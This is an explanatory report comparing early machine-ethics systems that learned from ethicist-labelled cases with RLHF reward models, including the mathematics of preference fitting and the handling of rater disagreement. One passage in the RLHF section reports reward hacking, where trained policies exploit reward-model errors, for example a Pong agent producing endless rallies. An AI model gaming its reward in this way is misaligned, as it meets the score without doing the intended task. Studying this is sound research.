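# Learning morality from human preferences: reward models as a successor to case-based machine ethics

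## Rules and examples as two ways to give a machine ethics

Machine ethics is the study of how to make computers and robots consider morality when they act. Researchers have mostly either written moral rules into the program or let the program learn from examples. A request to a chatbot can illustrate both approaches. A woman writes that her father has dementia and asks several times a day where his wife is. His wife died four years ago, and whenever someone tells him, he grieves as if hearing it for the first time. The daughter wants a sentence or two to say to him and suggests telling him that her mother is out shopping.

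A program might have two rules, one against helping anyone to deceive another person and one against causing needless suffering. It must first establish which rules apply to the request, and here both do. The shopping story is a deception, while the truth causes grief that he will have forgotten by the evening and will go through again tomorrow. The two rules alone don't settle what to do, so the programmers must have ranked them in advance or written an exception for people who cannot retain what they hear. With a ranking, the decision is mechanical, and anyone can read the ranking to see the reason for it. The program writes the story if avoiding suffering ranks first and declines if honesty does.

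A program trained on examples contains no such ranking. Its makers collected many moral situations and attached a verdict to each, producing a set of *labelled cases*. During training, an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its verdicts match the recorded ones as closely as possible. The program then judges the daughter's request by its resemblance to those cases. The request might resemble one in which a nurse comforts a dying man with a kind falsehood (acceptable) and another in which a son lies to his confused mother about her bank account (wrong). Which resemblance counts for more depends on features the program learned in training, which nobody wrote down.

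Today's chatbots also learn from *comparisons*. A *rater* is someone a developer pays or asks to choose the best of two or more answers. A rater might see the shopping story next to a reply that doesn't answer the father's question but invites him to talk about his wife. If raters mostly choose the invitation to talk, training makes the chatbot more likely to answer that way, without anyone having to decide whether it is permissible to lie to people with dementia.

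### Machine ethics and AI alignment

*Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) defines machine ethics as a field that seeks to implement moral decision-making faculties in computers and robots. *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (Vishwanath and Slavkovik, 2025) describes AI alignment as the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend and in keeping with human values. A system can meet one of these two aims without meeting the other. The daughter intends to get the shopping story, for example, but human values may or may not favour giving it to her.

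The two fields also draw on different parts of philosophy. According to Vishwanath and Slavkovik, machine ethicists mostly start from moral theories: utilitarianism, which ranks actions by the happiness and suffering they cause; deontology, which sets out duties and prohibitions; and virtue ethics, which focuses on good character. Alignment researchers see no agreement on which moral theory is right, so they use political philosophy and methods for combining many people's views.

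Both projects can leave open whether a machine can be a moral agent in the full sense, with intentions and free will. Allen and colleagues postpone that question and aim only for artificial agents that act *as if* they were moral agents.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

The two methods are usually called *top-down* and *bottom-up*, and mixtures of them are called *hybrid*. These terms appear in the subtitle of *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005). A top-down approach starts from principles stated in advance and applies them to cases. A bottom-up approach starts from examples or experience and lets moral behaviour develop out of them. A hybrid approach combines the two. *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) explains the first two most fully.

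Wallach describes a top-down system as one in which an ethical theory supplies the control architecture, and the program evaluates each possible action against that theory. The theory might be utilitarianism, the golden rule or Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The approach works best in a narrow domain where one theory already dominates. Medical ethics, for example, has four duties, usually listed as respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice, and finance has the weighing of costs against benefits. An engineer can treat such principles like any other constraint on a program. Allen and colleagues call the result a "bounded morality", in which the system will behave inoffensively as long as every situation fits the constraints its designers foresaw.

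Outside such a domain, the first problem is choosing a theory. Moral philosophers have argued for some three thousand years over whether any single theory covers everything that matters morally, as Wallach points out, so a machine built on one of them will not satisfy everybody. The second problem is that principles can conflict. Asimov's laws forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm, require it to obey orders unless that would break the first law, and require it to protect itself unless that would break either of the others. His stories depend on cases in which these simple laws conflict. In one of them, retold in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023), any movement brings the robot closer to breaking one law or another, so it stands still while its human colleagues are in danger.

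A theory with only one principle avoids conflicts between principles, but Allen and colleagues observe that some key principles look computationally intractable because an action's consequences have no obvious end. A utilitarian program working on the daughter's request would have to estimate how much each reply would distress the father and the daughter, what would happen if he caught her lying, and how a habit of comforting lies would affect the family, and the theory doesn't specify where to stop. Allen and colleagues therefore ask philosophers how a moral theory is supposed to guide people if nobody can run it as a program.

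Bottom-up approaches do not require designers to choose a moral theory first. Wallach described the goal as "an ideal to be discovered". Designers create an environment in which an agent tries out courses of action, learns from them and receives a reward when its behaviour is morally praiseworthy. The techniques Wallach had in mind included simulated evolution, in which programs that cooperate may outlast programs that cheat, and moral schooling modelled on child development as described by the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg. He also saw a practical advantage, since engineers could educate one system and then copy the software, whereas every child has to start from nothing. Skills that develop this way, if they develop at all, should fit together with the rest of the system.

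Wallach was cautious about whether learning and evolution would succeed. Both are slow even on fast computers, and he thought success would depend largely on future technological breakthroughs. Some of those have since come, in the form of neural networks trained on enormous quantities of text. He was also unsure what goal an evolving moral agent should have, or how anyone could define that goal usefully for a system that organises itself, and faster learning does not resolve this. Allen and colleagues write that a developmental approach might be the most practicable, but it does not reliably turn children into moral adults, so there is reason to wonder how reliable it would be for machines.

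Rules cannot cover every situation, and designers cannot control what a learner picks up. The obvious response is to combine the two methods, which is how Vishwanath and Slavkovik present the hybrid approach. Engineers already tend to work this way, analysing a problem from above and assembling components from below. Virtue is an older model for the combination. *Merging Top-Down and Bottom-Up* (2009), a book chapter on artificial moral agents, treats the virtues as a hybrid because people can describe honesty or kindness explicitly but acquire them through practice. For the daughter's chatbot, a hybrid might learn its tone and tact from raters' comparisons while following a written principle that it must not supply a false statement of fact. That principle would allow the reply that invites the father to talk but rule out the shopping story, however many raters liked it.

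### What people approve of and what is right

The last example introduced a distinction that the whole dispute depends on. A *descriptive claim* is about what people do, prefer or believe, while a *normative claim* is about what someone ought to do, or what is right. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) gives an example of each. "Many people find deception to be unethical" is descriptive, although its topic is ethics, and a survey could show it to be false. "Lying is unethical" is normative, and a survey could at most show how many people agree with it.

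Kim and colleagues point out that "values" can mean either what people happen to prefer or principles that someone could reasonably defend. "Aligning AI with human values" therefore describes two projects, one that requires measuring preferences well and another that requires an argument about which principles should guide the machine.

The classic warning about moving from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). Hume remarked that the moralists he read began with ordinary statements of fact about God or human affairs, then switched without notice to statements about what ought to be. He thought this change was easy to miss but very important. Because an "ought" expresses something new, he argued, a writer should explain how it follows from statements that contain none.

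In the chatbot's case, the first kind of sentence would be "Most raters preferred the reply that invites the father to talk," and the second would be "Therefore the chatbot ought to give that reply." Many people will accept the second sentence, and it may well be true, but it does not follow from the first without a further premise.

Allen and colleagues, who were among the founders of machine ethics, expected some philosophers to complain that bringing human psychology into the field meant "confusing the ethics that people have with the ethics they should have". They did not think this justified leaving psychology out, because appropriate emotional reactions might prove crucial to moral development, and excluding them at the start would prejudge the question. This is a fair defense of studying how people come to be moral, but it does not make people's verdicts correct. They come closer to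 conceding this when they discuss testing. In a proposed "moral Turing test", a judge reads paired descriptions of human and machine actions, with identifying details removed, and the machine fails if the judge can pick it out more often than chance. Allen and the co-authors who devised the test saw that it might set the standard too low, since a machine could pass by behaving no better than people do.

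### Where learning from raters belongs

The comparisons in the opening example are part of a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a *reward model*, a network that scores answers, to give higher scores to the answers raters preferred. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. This report examines the claim that RLHF continues the bottom-up approach to machine ethics, as a much larger-scale successor to programs that learned from labelled cases.

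Tennant and colleagues place methods for building morality into machines on a continuum from hard-coded rules to pure learning. They put RLHF at the learning end because it involves no direct statement of any moral principle. They also count training on scenarios that people have labelled permissible or impermissible as bottom-up, so case-based training and RLHF belong to the same category. Their main example of what RLHF does well is reducing toxic language. Developers have used it to make models produce less of it without first defining toxicity in every possible form of words, a task that top-down designers could never finish. Kim and colleagues, writing before today's chatbots were widely used, made much the same distinction. Their stock example of a bottom-up system was one that learns fairness from lay people's perceptions.

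Reward models also inherit the weaknesses that Tennant and colleagues list for bottom-up learning. There is no guarantee that a bottom-up learner has acquired the values its designers intended. It may find ways to collect a high reward without behaving well, and it will absorb its raters' disagreements and their culture, which users may not share. For these reasons Tennant and colleagues favour hybrids. They treat the question of which values a machine should have, and who should decide, as outside their scope.

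Vishwanath and Slavkovik treat RLHF as a technique of AI alignment, a field whose connection with ethics they call "rather weak", and they describe what it captures as human consensus. Their classification and that of Tennant and colleagues can both be right, because Tennant and colleagues go by how the behaviour gets into the machine, while Vishwanath and Slavkovik go by what the researchers were trying to achieve. In that case, RLHF has the method of bottom-up machine ethics but may or may not have its subject matter.

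The reward in Wallach's sketch went to *morally praiseworthy* behaviour, so somebody had to judge what deserved praise. A rater who picks the better of two answers may be making such a judgment, or may just prefer how one of them reads. The same uncertainty exists in machine ethics. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed the field's research on agents that learn from rewards and found that most papers did not state which ethical standard they were using. Some systems, including a robot chef that learned to cook meals its owner would like, seemed to them to learn preferences with no particular ethical force.

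Facts about raters' choices support a conclusion about what a machine ought to do only if we add a further normative claim, the *bridge premise*. Which bridge premise, if any, links the two?

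## Learning from cases labelled by ethicists

Some of the earliest systems learned from cases labelled by ethicists, because the designers thought that people who study moral questions for a living give the most trustworthy answers. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes one of these systems, MedEthEx, which advised healthcare workers on a single type of dilemma.

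The team, two computer scientists and a philosopher, had started with JEREMY, a top-down program that applied Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. The user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring to each person, and how likely that was. JEREMY turned the estimates into numbers, multiplied and added them, and recommended the action with the highest total. The arithmetic worked, but the team gave up on the theory because most ethicists think it can permit serious violations of one person's rights, such as killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. So ethicists' intuitions had helped to choose the theory before ethicists labelled any cases.

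The team turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several *prima facie duties*. A person should fulfil each one unless a stronger duty overrides it on that occasion. Ross gave no procedure except intuition for deciding which duty is stronger, and Anderson and colleagues worried that this would let people justify whatever they already wanted to do. They hoped to find the missing procedure by having a program work out a principle that fitted cases in which ethicists agreed on the answer.

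### How MedEthEx learns a principle

A competent adult refuses a treatment that a healthcare worker has recommended. Should the worker try again to change the patient's mind, or accept the decision? MedEthEx considers three duties:

- *Nonmaleficence* is the duty not to cause harm, which here includes not letting preventable harm happen to the patient.
- *Beneficence* is the duty to improve the patient's quality of life.
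- *Respect for autonomy* is the duty to let patients make their own decisions. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation, no outside pressure such as lack of money forces the choice, and nothing internal, such as pain or an irrational fear, distorts it.

An expert scores both actions on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. In one training case, a patient who will probably die without an antibiotic refuses it because of long-standing religious beliefs. Accepting his decision scores −2 on nonmaleficence, −2 on beneficence and +2 on autonomy. Trying again to persuade him scores +2, +2 and −1. The autonomy score is only −1 because the worker would be arguing with him, not forcing the drug on him. The ethicists judge that the worker should accept the decision, since it is fully autonomous and concerns the patient's own body.

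The program then subtracts the scores of the wrong action from those of the right one, which gives −4, −4 and +3 for the antibiotic case. The table shows these differences for all four training cases.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Right action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, for religious reasons | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| A drug that would only ease some symptoms of a virus, because of a false rumour | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
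| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Safe surgery to remove a disfiguring growth, because of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Swapping the two actions in each case produces four negative examples, in which the program would be recommending the wrong action. MedEthEx uses *inductive logic programming*, a technique that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. The rules must cover every positive example and no negative one. MedEthEx learned that one action is preferable to the other if the differences in its favour meet at least one of these conditions:

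- autonomy is at least 3;
- nonmaleficence is at least −1, beneficence at least −3 and autonomy at least −1;
- nonmaleficence is at least 1 and autonomy at least −2;
- beneficence is at least 3 and autonomy at least −2.

Under this rule, the worker should challenge a decision that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any harm or deprive the patient of a large improvement in quality of life. Otherwise, the worker should accept it.

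This dilemma has 18 possible combinations of scores: three levels of harm, three levels of lost benefit, and a decision that either is or isn't fully autonomous. The antibiotic case alone settles the nine combinations with a fully autonomous decision, because if a fully autonomous refusal prevails when the patient will probably die, it also prevails when less is at stake. For the other nine, the principle recommends accepting the decision in two and challenging it in seven.

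Some of those seven verdicts go beyond the evidence. Suppose a patient believes the same false rumour and refuses a drug that would prevent a minor harm but wouldn't otherwise improve his life. Trying again has differences of +2, 0 and −2, which meet the condition that nonmaleficence is at least 1 and autonomy at least −2, so MedEthEx recommends trying again. But none of the four labelled cases involves harm without a lost benefit. They would also fit a rule that counted harm and lost benefit equally and challenged a less than fully autonomous decision only when the two differences added up to 4. Under that rule, the recommendation would be to accept this patient's refusal. MedEthEx recommends trying again instead because its algorithm is biased towards rules that constrain as few duties as possible.

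Anderson and colleagues count the principle's answers to all 18 combinations as correct, so their ethicist presumably agreed with this one. They also present the principle as support for Ross's view that avoiding harm matters more than doing good. The four training cases support this only weakly, since they fit just as well with the view that the two matter equally. The team expected some of the program's guesses to be wrong. When an ethicist's label for a new case contradicts the principle, the program revises the principle. The team compares this to *reflective equilibrium*, the philosopher John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together.

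The program could not replace its logical conditions with a weighted sum of the duty scores, because no fixed positive weights fit the training cases. If the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy are *n*, *b* and *a*, the antibiotic case requires 3*a* to be greater than 4*n* + 4*b*. The chemotherapy case requires 2*n* + 2*b* to be greater than 2*a*, and doubling both sides makes 4*n* + 4*b* greater than 4*a*. Together, these would make 3*a* greater than 4*a*, which is impossible when *a* is positive. The learned conditions can let full autonomy override the other duties, rather than just giving it a heavy weight.

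### GenEth and its dialogue with ethicists

The designers of MedEthEx chose its duties in advance. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe a successor that builds its list of duties by questioning an ethicist. GenEth starts with no features or duties, and with a principle under which all actions are equally good. The ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible actions and then enters cases one at a time, giving for each the right action, the morally relevant features and how strongly each feature is present. GenEth infers a duty to maximise a feature, such as respect for autonomy, if the right action has more of it than the other action, and a duty to minimise a feature, such as harm, if the right action has less of it.

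GenEth also checks for contradictions, which occur when two cases have the same features to the same degree but opposite verdicts. The ethicist must then either change a verdict or find a difference between the cases. In the dementia example, if an ethicist described both the nurse's lie to the dying man and the son's lie about his mother's bank account only as "deception that spares someone distress", GenEth would detect a contradiction. The ethicist might then add a feature for whether the liar profits from the lie. Sometimes the difference is one of degree, and the ethicist widens a feature's scale instead.

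Anderson and Anderson illustrate this with a car that can take control from its driver. In one case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane though the road ahead is clear, and the car should take over. That case needs features for staying in lane and for respecting the driver's autonomy. In another, the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, and the car should not take over. This case adds two more features, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people.

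The principle that GenEth learns has the same form as MedEthEx's:

*Action 1 is preferable to action 2 if (Δd₁ ≥ v₁ and Δd₂ ≥ v₂ and …) or (Δd₁ ≥ w₁ and Δd₂ ≥ w₂ and …) or …*

Here Δd₁ is how much better action 1 does than action 2 on duty 1, and v₁ and w₁ are minimum values that the program learns. The program starts with minimums so low that every case passes, then raises them until every negative example fails. If this also excludes a positive example, the program adds another set of minimums, and a case passes if it meets any one of the sets.

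After six driving cases, GenEth had learned a principle with five alternative conditions for preferring an action. In Anderson and Anderson's summary, staying in lane is important, the car should avoid collisions and harm to people, and it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. That summary is sensible, but the actual conditions have a serious gap. One makes an action preferable if it does better on staying in lane, whatever else it does, and another makes an action preferable if it does better on preventing imminent harm. If a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian and the car could take control and hold the lane, holding the lane is preferable under the first condition and swerving is preferable under the second. GenEth treats this as a tie, so it rates hitting the pedestrian as no worse than leaving the lane.

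One more labelled case would fix this gap, and Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything an assisted-driving system might face. The gap is also easy to find, because anyone can read the principle and test it against cases.

### The Ethical Turing Test

To evaluate GenEth, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions and compared their answers with the program's. This Ethical Turing Test, as they called it, adapts the moral Turing test but sets a higher standard by comparing the machine with ethicists instead of people in general. The questions covered reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question.

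One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers, about 85%, with individual rates ranging from 75% to 89%. Guessing between two actions would match their answers about half the time, so this is a good result for a small test.

However, about 60% of the questions came from the cases GenEth had trained on. The program was bound to reproduce the recorded verdicts on those, so agreement there shows only that other ethicists share the verdicts. Only the remaining questions, about eleven, test whether the learned principles extend to new cases. Anderson and Anderson also expected that rewording the questions to make the relevant ethical features clearer would raise the score. They may be right, but agreement would then depend partly on the ethicists judging each case by the features the program already uses.

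The most disputed topic was whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx was built for. The team had chosen medical ethics in 2006 partly because they thought its experts agreed more than those in other areas of applied ethics. Even perfect agreement would establish only the descriptive claim that the program answers as ethicists do. The program's answers would then be right only if the ethicists' answers were.

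### Learning without a stated principle

Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network to classify the kind of cases ethicists use, in which someone kills another person or lets them die, as acceptable or unacceptable. Wallach (2007) reports in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* that there were 22 training cases. In one, labelled permissible, Jack kills Jill and innocent lives are saved; in another, labelled impermissible, Jack kills Jill and makes a lot of money.

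Guarini wanted to test *particularism*, a family of views that are sceptical about the role of general principles in moral judgment. He thought particularists may underestimate how much certain principles matter. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy had suggested that neural networks could help to explain how people judge without principles, and a network that sorts cases correctly without containing any stated principle might seem to support particularism. Guarini's later paper *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* uses further networks to cast doubt on Dancy's suggestion. It argues that people judge the similarity of cases along several dimensions, and that short, stateable principles are attempts to describe those dimensions.

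Bruce McLaren's two programs had a more limited aim and left the verdict to people. *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (McLaren, 2006) discusses both as examples of case-based reasoning, in which a program handles a new problem by comparing it with stored ones. One of them, Truth-Teller, compares pairs of cases about whether to tell the truth. Given the daughter's request, a program of this kind could point out how her case resembles the nurse's and how it differs, but the daughter would have to decide what the comparison meant.

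Given a new dilemma in professional engineering ethics, SIROCCO retrieves past cases and principles that are likely to be relevant. Moral principles are too abstract for a program to apply directly to concrete facts, as *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (McLaren, 2003) points out. But experts who explain their decisions in particular cases often say which facts a principle applied to. SIROCCO addresses the problem by using these links between principles and facts, so that a principle's meaning comes from the record of how experts have applied it.

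### Whether to rely on ethicists

The method depends on the labels being worth learning. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, argue that making moral decisions every day does not make everyone an expert in ethics, which takes study and experience. In a later chapter, they write that ordinary people are unlikely to be the best judges of what to do in a moral dilemma. Ross earlier held a similar view and compared the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people to the observations on which a natural science rests. These views support the method's premise that when ethicists agree about a case, their verdict is good evidence of what is right.

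The ethicists' agreement matters as much as their expertise. In *GenEth*, the Andersons reject the view that moral judgments are merely relative to a person or society, and they point out that ethicists agree about many particular cases. They expect more agreement about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat one another. They say machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. GenEth can still help in those cases by showing whether the ethicists disagree about which features matter, how strongly those features are present or how to weigh them.

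In practice, the consensus behind the labels could rest on the views of a few people. The MedEthEx team relied on a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and on the intuitions of the project's own ethicist, whose views they said reflected a general consensus.

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to any reliance on intuitions. They argue that an intuition is not an argument, that morally irrelevant details can change people's intuitions, and that ethicists' intuitions may be no more reliable than anyone else's. They also find it odd to train autonomous machines on human intuitions if people build them partly to avoid human error. They argue that a machine cannot stay out of disputed cases, since doing nothing is also a choice. For example, a system that reminds patients to take their medicine must either report a refusal to a supervisor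 or not report it.

Hooker and Kim think the Andersons' treatment of autonomy is especially weak. They imagine a company that gives false evidence against a manager and sends her to prison to raise its share price. If ten thousand people each gain one point of benefit, they argue, the program must score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to protect her, although −2 would be enough if only one person gained. This argument wrongly assumes that the program adds up the scores. MedEthEx accepts a fully autonomous refusal however much benefit would be lost, and GenEth could learn a similar condition to protect the manager.

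Hooker and Kim's other example is more damaging. The Andersons considered a patient who refuses a medicine that would make him slightly more comfortable. Following Buchanan and Brock, they concluded that the reminder system should not tell a supervisor, because telling would violate the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim reply that telling the supervisor doesn't stop the patient from doing anything. He may prefer that the supervisor not know, but on their account an action violates someone's autonomy only if it interferes with what that person plans to do. They looked for a justification of the opposite view in Buchanan and Brock's book and found only expert opinion.

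The learning algorithm can't determine which side is right about the patient, because it takes the scores as given and would find a principle to fit either set. Hooker and Kim propose a top-down solution that derives rules from requirements of consistency, such as that people's reasons for acting must still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acts the same way. People must still work out the facts and identify the reasons behind an action, but Hooker and Kim say their method no longer needs moral intuitions.

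### What people must do before the program can learn

A main reason Anderson and Anderson used inductive logic programming was that its decisions can be explained. A user can see which condition led to a recommendation and which labelled cases led to that condition. They also thought the technique suited ethics because cases on which experts agree are scarce. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) later took the approach beyond giving advice by applying it to a simulated and a real robot.

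MedEthEx could learn from four cases because people had already reduced every possible patient to one of 18 combinations of scores. That reduction takes moral judgment, and after training, doctors who use the program must make it for each new patient. For example, a doctor must decide whether a patient's refusal is fully autonomous, and the recommendation often depends on the answer. The program's questions, which are based on ethicists' knowledge, help the doctor decide, but the program can't examine the patient.

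MedEthEx's three duties also leave out most of ethics. Honesty is not among them, so the system could not advise the daughter whose father keeps asking for his wife. An ethicist using GenEth could add honesty as a feature, but would then have to decide how serious it is to lie to a man who will have forgotten the lie by evening. That judgment is most of what the daughter needs. Training on raters' comparisons avoids the need to score such features by hand, but it leaves no written principle like the one that made the pedestrian problem easy to find.

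## Learning a reward from raters' comparisons

Engineers developed RLHF to teach behaviour that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or describe in a formula, not to teach ethics. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games. To teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip, the researchers compared pairs of video clips, each a second or two long. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. The researchers used comparisons because people gave them more consistently than numerical scores.

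Similarly, many people could say which of two replies to the daughter's request is better without being able to state a rule about lying to people with dementia.

### From prompts to comparisons

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Most of the *prompts* (the requests that people type) used for the comparisons came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT, and hired contractors wrote the rest. The contractors also wrote examples of good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers to produce a starting model.

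A language model chooses each word partly at random, so it can give many different answers to the same prompt. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the team sampled four to nine answers, and a contractor with written instructions ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a simpler arrangement at the AI company Anthropic. Raters talked with a model that offered two answers at every turn, and they continued the conversation from the answer they chose.

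Few of these comparisons were about explicitly moral questions. The contractors who categorised the InstructGPT prompts found that only 1.1% of those used to train the reward model asked for a moral judgment. The daughter's request might not have counted, since she asks what to say to her father, not whether it is right to say it. Much of what a reward model learns about morality comes from requests for stories, summaries and advice, whereas ethicists' cases were all chosen for their moral content.

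### Fitting the reward model

The reward model is usually a language model that engineers have altered to produce a single number instead of text. It takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, *r*. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns two scores into a prediction about raters:

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

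The predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A scores 1 point higher, and 95% if A scores 3 points higher. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one will beat the other.

Training adjusts the network to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the comparisons:

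loss = −log *P*(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

The loss is close to zero when the model gives the rater's choice a high probability, and large when it gives that choice a probability near zero.

Suppose 100 raters compare two replies to the daughter. Of these, 73 choose answer A, which invites her father to talk about his wife, and 27 choose answer B, the shopping story. If the model scores the two equally, the average loss is 0.69. If it scores A 3 points higher, it predicts the 73 choices better but gives the other 27 such a low probability that the average loss rises to 0.86. The loss is lowest, at 0.58, when the gap is log(73/27), or about 1. The model's predicted probability that a rater chooses A is then 0.73, the same as the share who did.

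Real data rarely show directly how divided raters are. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so the network must estimate the division from raters' choices between similar answers. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on comparisons held back from training. The models trained on helpfulness data predicted very accurately how often raters would prefer one answer to another, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. This is good evidence for the descriptive claim that a reward model can predict which answers raters will prefer when the answers are similar to those in its training data.

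The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction. No score therefore marks the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' answers averaged zero. If raters compare two cruel replies to the daughter, the less cruel one gets the higher score, but the comparison does not record that both were wrong. Guarini's network learned from labels such as "impermissible", which do record that an act is wrong.

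### Training the policy

In the last stage, the reward model replaces the raters. Engineers call the model they train at this stage the *policy*, because they treat it as a rule that gives every possible answer a probability. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Nobody needs to read the answers, so developers can continue training for as long as they wish.

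During training, the policy can move towards answers unlike any that raters compared, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. Their program for the tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which produced endless rallies. Bai and colleagues tested for this problem by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a reward model to each half. They trained a policy to score well on the first model and checked its answers with the second. The two scores rose together at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the first model's scores were higher than the second's, because the policy was partly exploiting the first model's errors.

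One remedy is to collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers and refit the reward model, which Bai and colleagues did roughly every week. Another is to penalise the policy for drifting away from the starting model. With the penalty, training maximises the average value of

*r*(answer) − β × log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

π(answer) is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, and π₀(answer) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The average of log(π(answer)/π₀(answer)) over the policy's answers is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they differ more. The weight β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Ouyang and colleagues also added a term that rewarded the policy for predicting ordinary text, because without it the policy was losing some of its other skills.

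The policy that maximises this objective has an exact formula, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

π(answer) = π₀(answer) × e^(*r*(answer)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to 1. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give the daughter either reply. The odds of A against B are then e^(gap/β), and the gap is about 1. With a penalty weight of 1, the odds are 2.7 to 1, so the policy gives answer A 73% of the time. With a weight of 0.1, they are e¹⁰ to 1, and the shopping story appears about once in 22,000 answers.

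The difference is easier to explain if A scores 1 and B scores 0. A policy that always gives A has an average reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.69β, while a policy that gives A 73% of the time has an average reward of 0.73 and a penalty of only 0.11β. When the weight β is 1, the mixed policy has the higher reward after subtracting the penalty, 0.62 against 0.31. When β is 0.1, the penalty is so small that always giving A is better, 0.93 against 0.72.

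With a weight of 1, the trained model gives answer A 73% of the time, matching the 73% of raters who preferred it. This match also depends on the starting model being equally likely to give either answer. If the starting model had learned from its training text to give the shopping story 90% of the time, the same reward and weight would produce answer A only 23% of the time.

Developers can also train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the formula for the best policy so that β × log(π(answer)/π₀(answer)) replaces the score. The unknown *Z* is the same for both answers, so it cancels out of the gap between their scores. The policy can then learn from the comparisons with the same loss as before. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reports that it matched or outperformed existing RLHF algorithms with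 almost no tuning. In the example, a DPO policy that fits the 100 choices perfectly would still give answer A 73% of the time at a weight of 1 and almost always at 0.1.

### What happens to the minority's view

At a weight of 0.1, the 27 raters who preferred the shopping story have practically no effect on what the chatbot tells people. They did affect the reward model, since the gap would have been much larger if all 100 raters had agreed, but their influence is lost when the policy is trained to maximise the score.

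*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which there is no penalty and the model gives only the majority's answer. Actual penalties can be close to zero. Bai and colleagues used a weight of 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary. Their model did not necessarily give every prompt a single answer, because a real training run need not reach the optimum in the formula. But they say that language models trained with reinforcement learning typically have a much narrower range of outputs.

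The 2024 paper proposes a different penalty that would make the policy give each answer as often as raters prefer it. The daughter would then have a 27% chance of getting the shopping story. That seems reasonable if the choice is a matter of taste, and the paper proposes matching only for prompts with no single correct answer, but somebody must first decide which prompts those are. If it is wrong to deceive the father, the 27 raters made a mistake, and a chatbot should not reproduce it a quarter of the time. If reasonable people can disagree, always giving A suppresses a legitimate view, and may also be unfair if the 27 mostly belong to one community.

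The fitted gap is not enough to settle this, because it would be about 1 in each of these cases. It would also be about 1 if the raters did not disagree but were each torn, and would each pick A 73 times out of 100. Choosing a penalty weight therefore involves a normative decision about how to treat disagreement, even if the engineers are only trying to keep training stable.

### Who the raters were and what they were told

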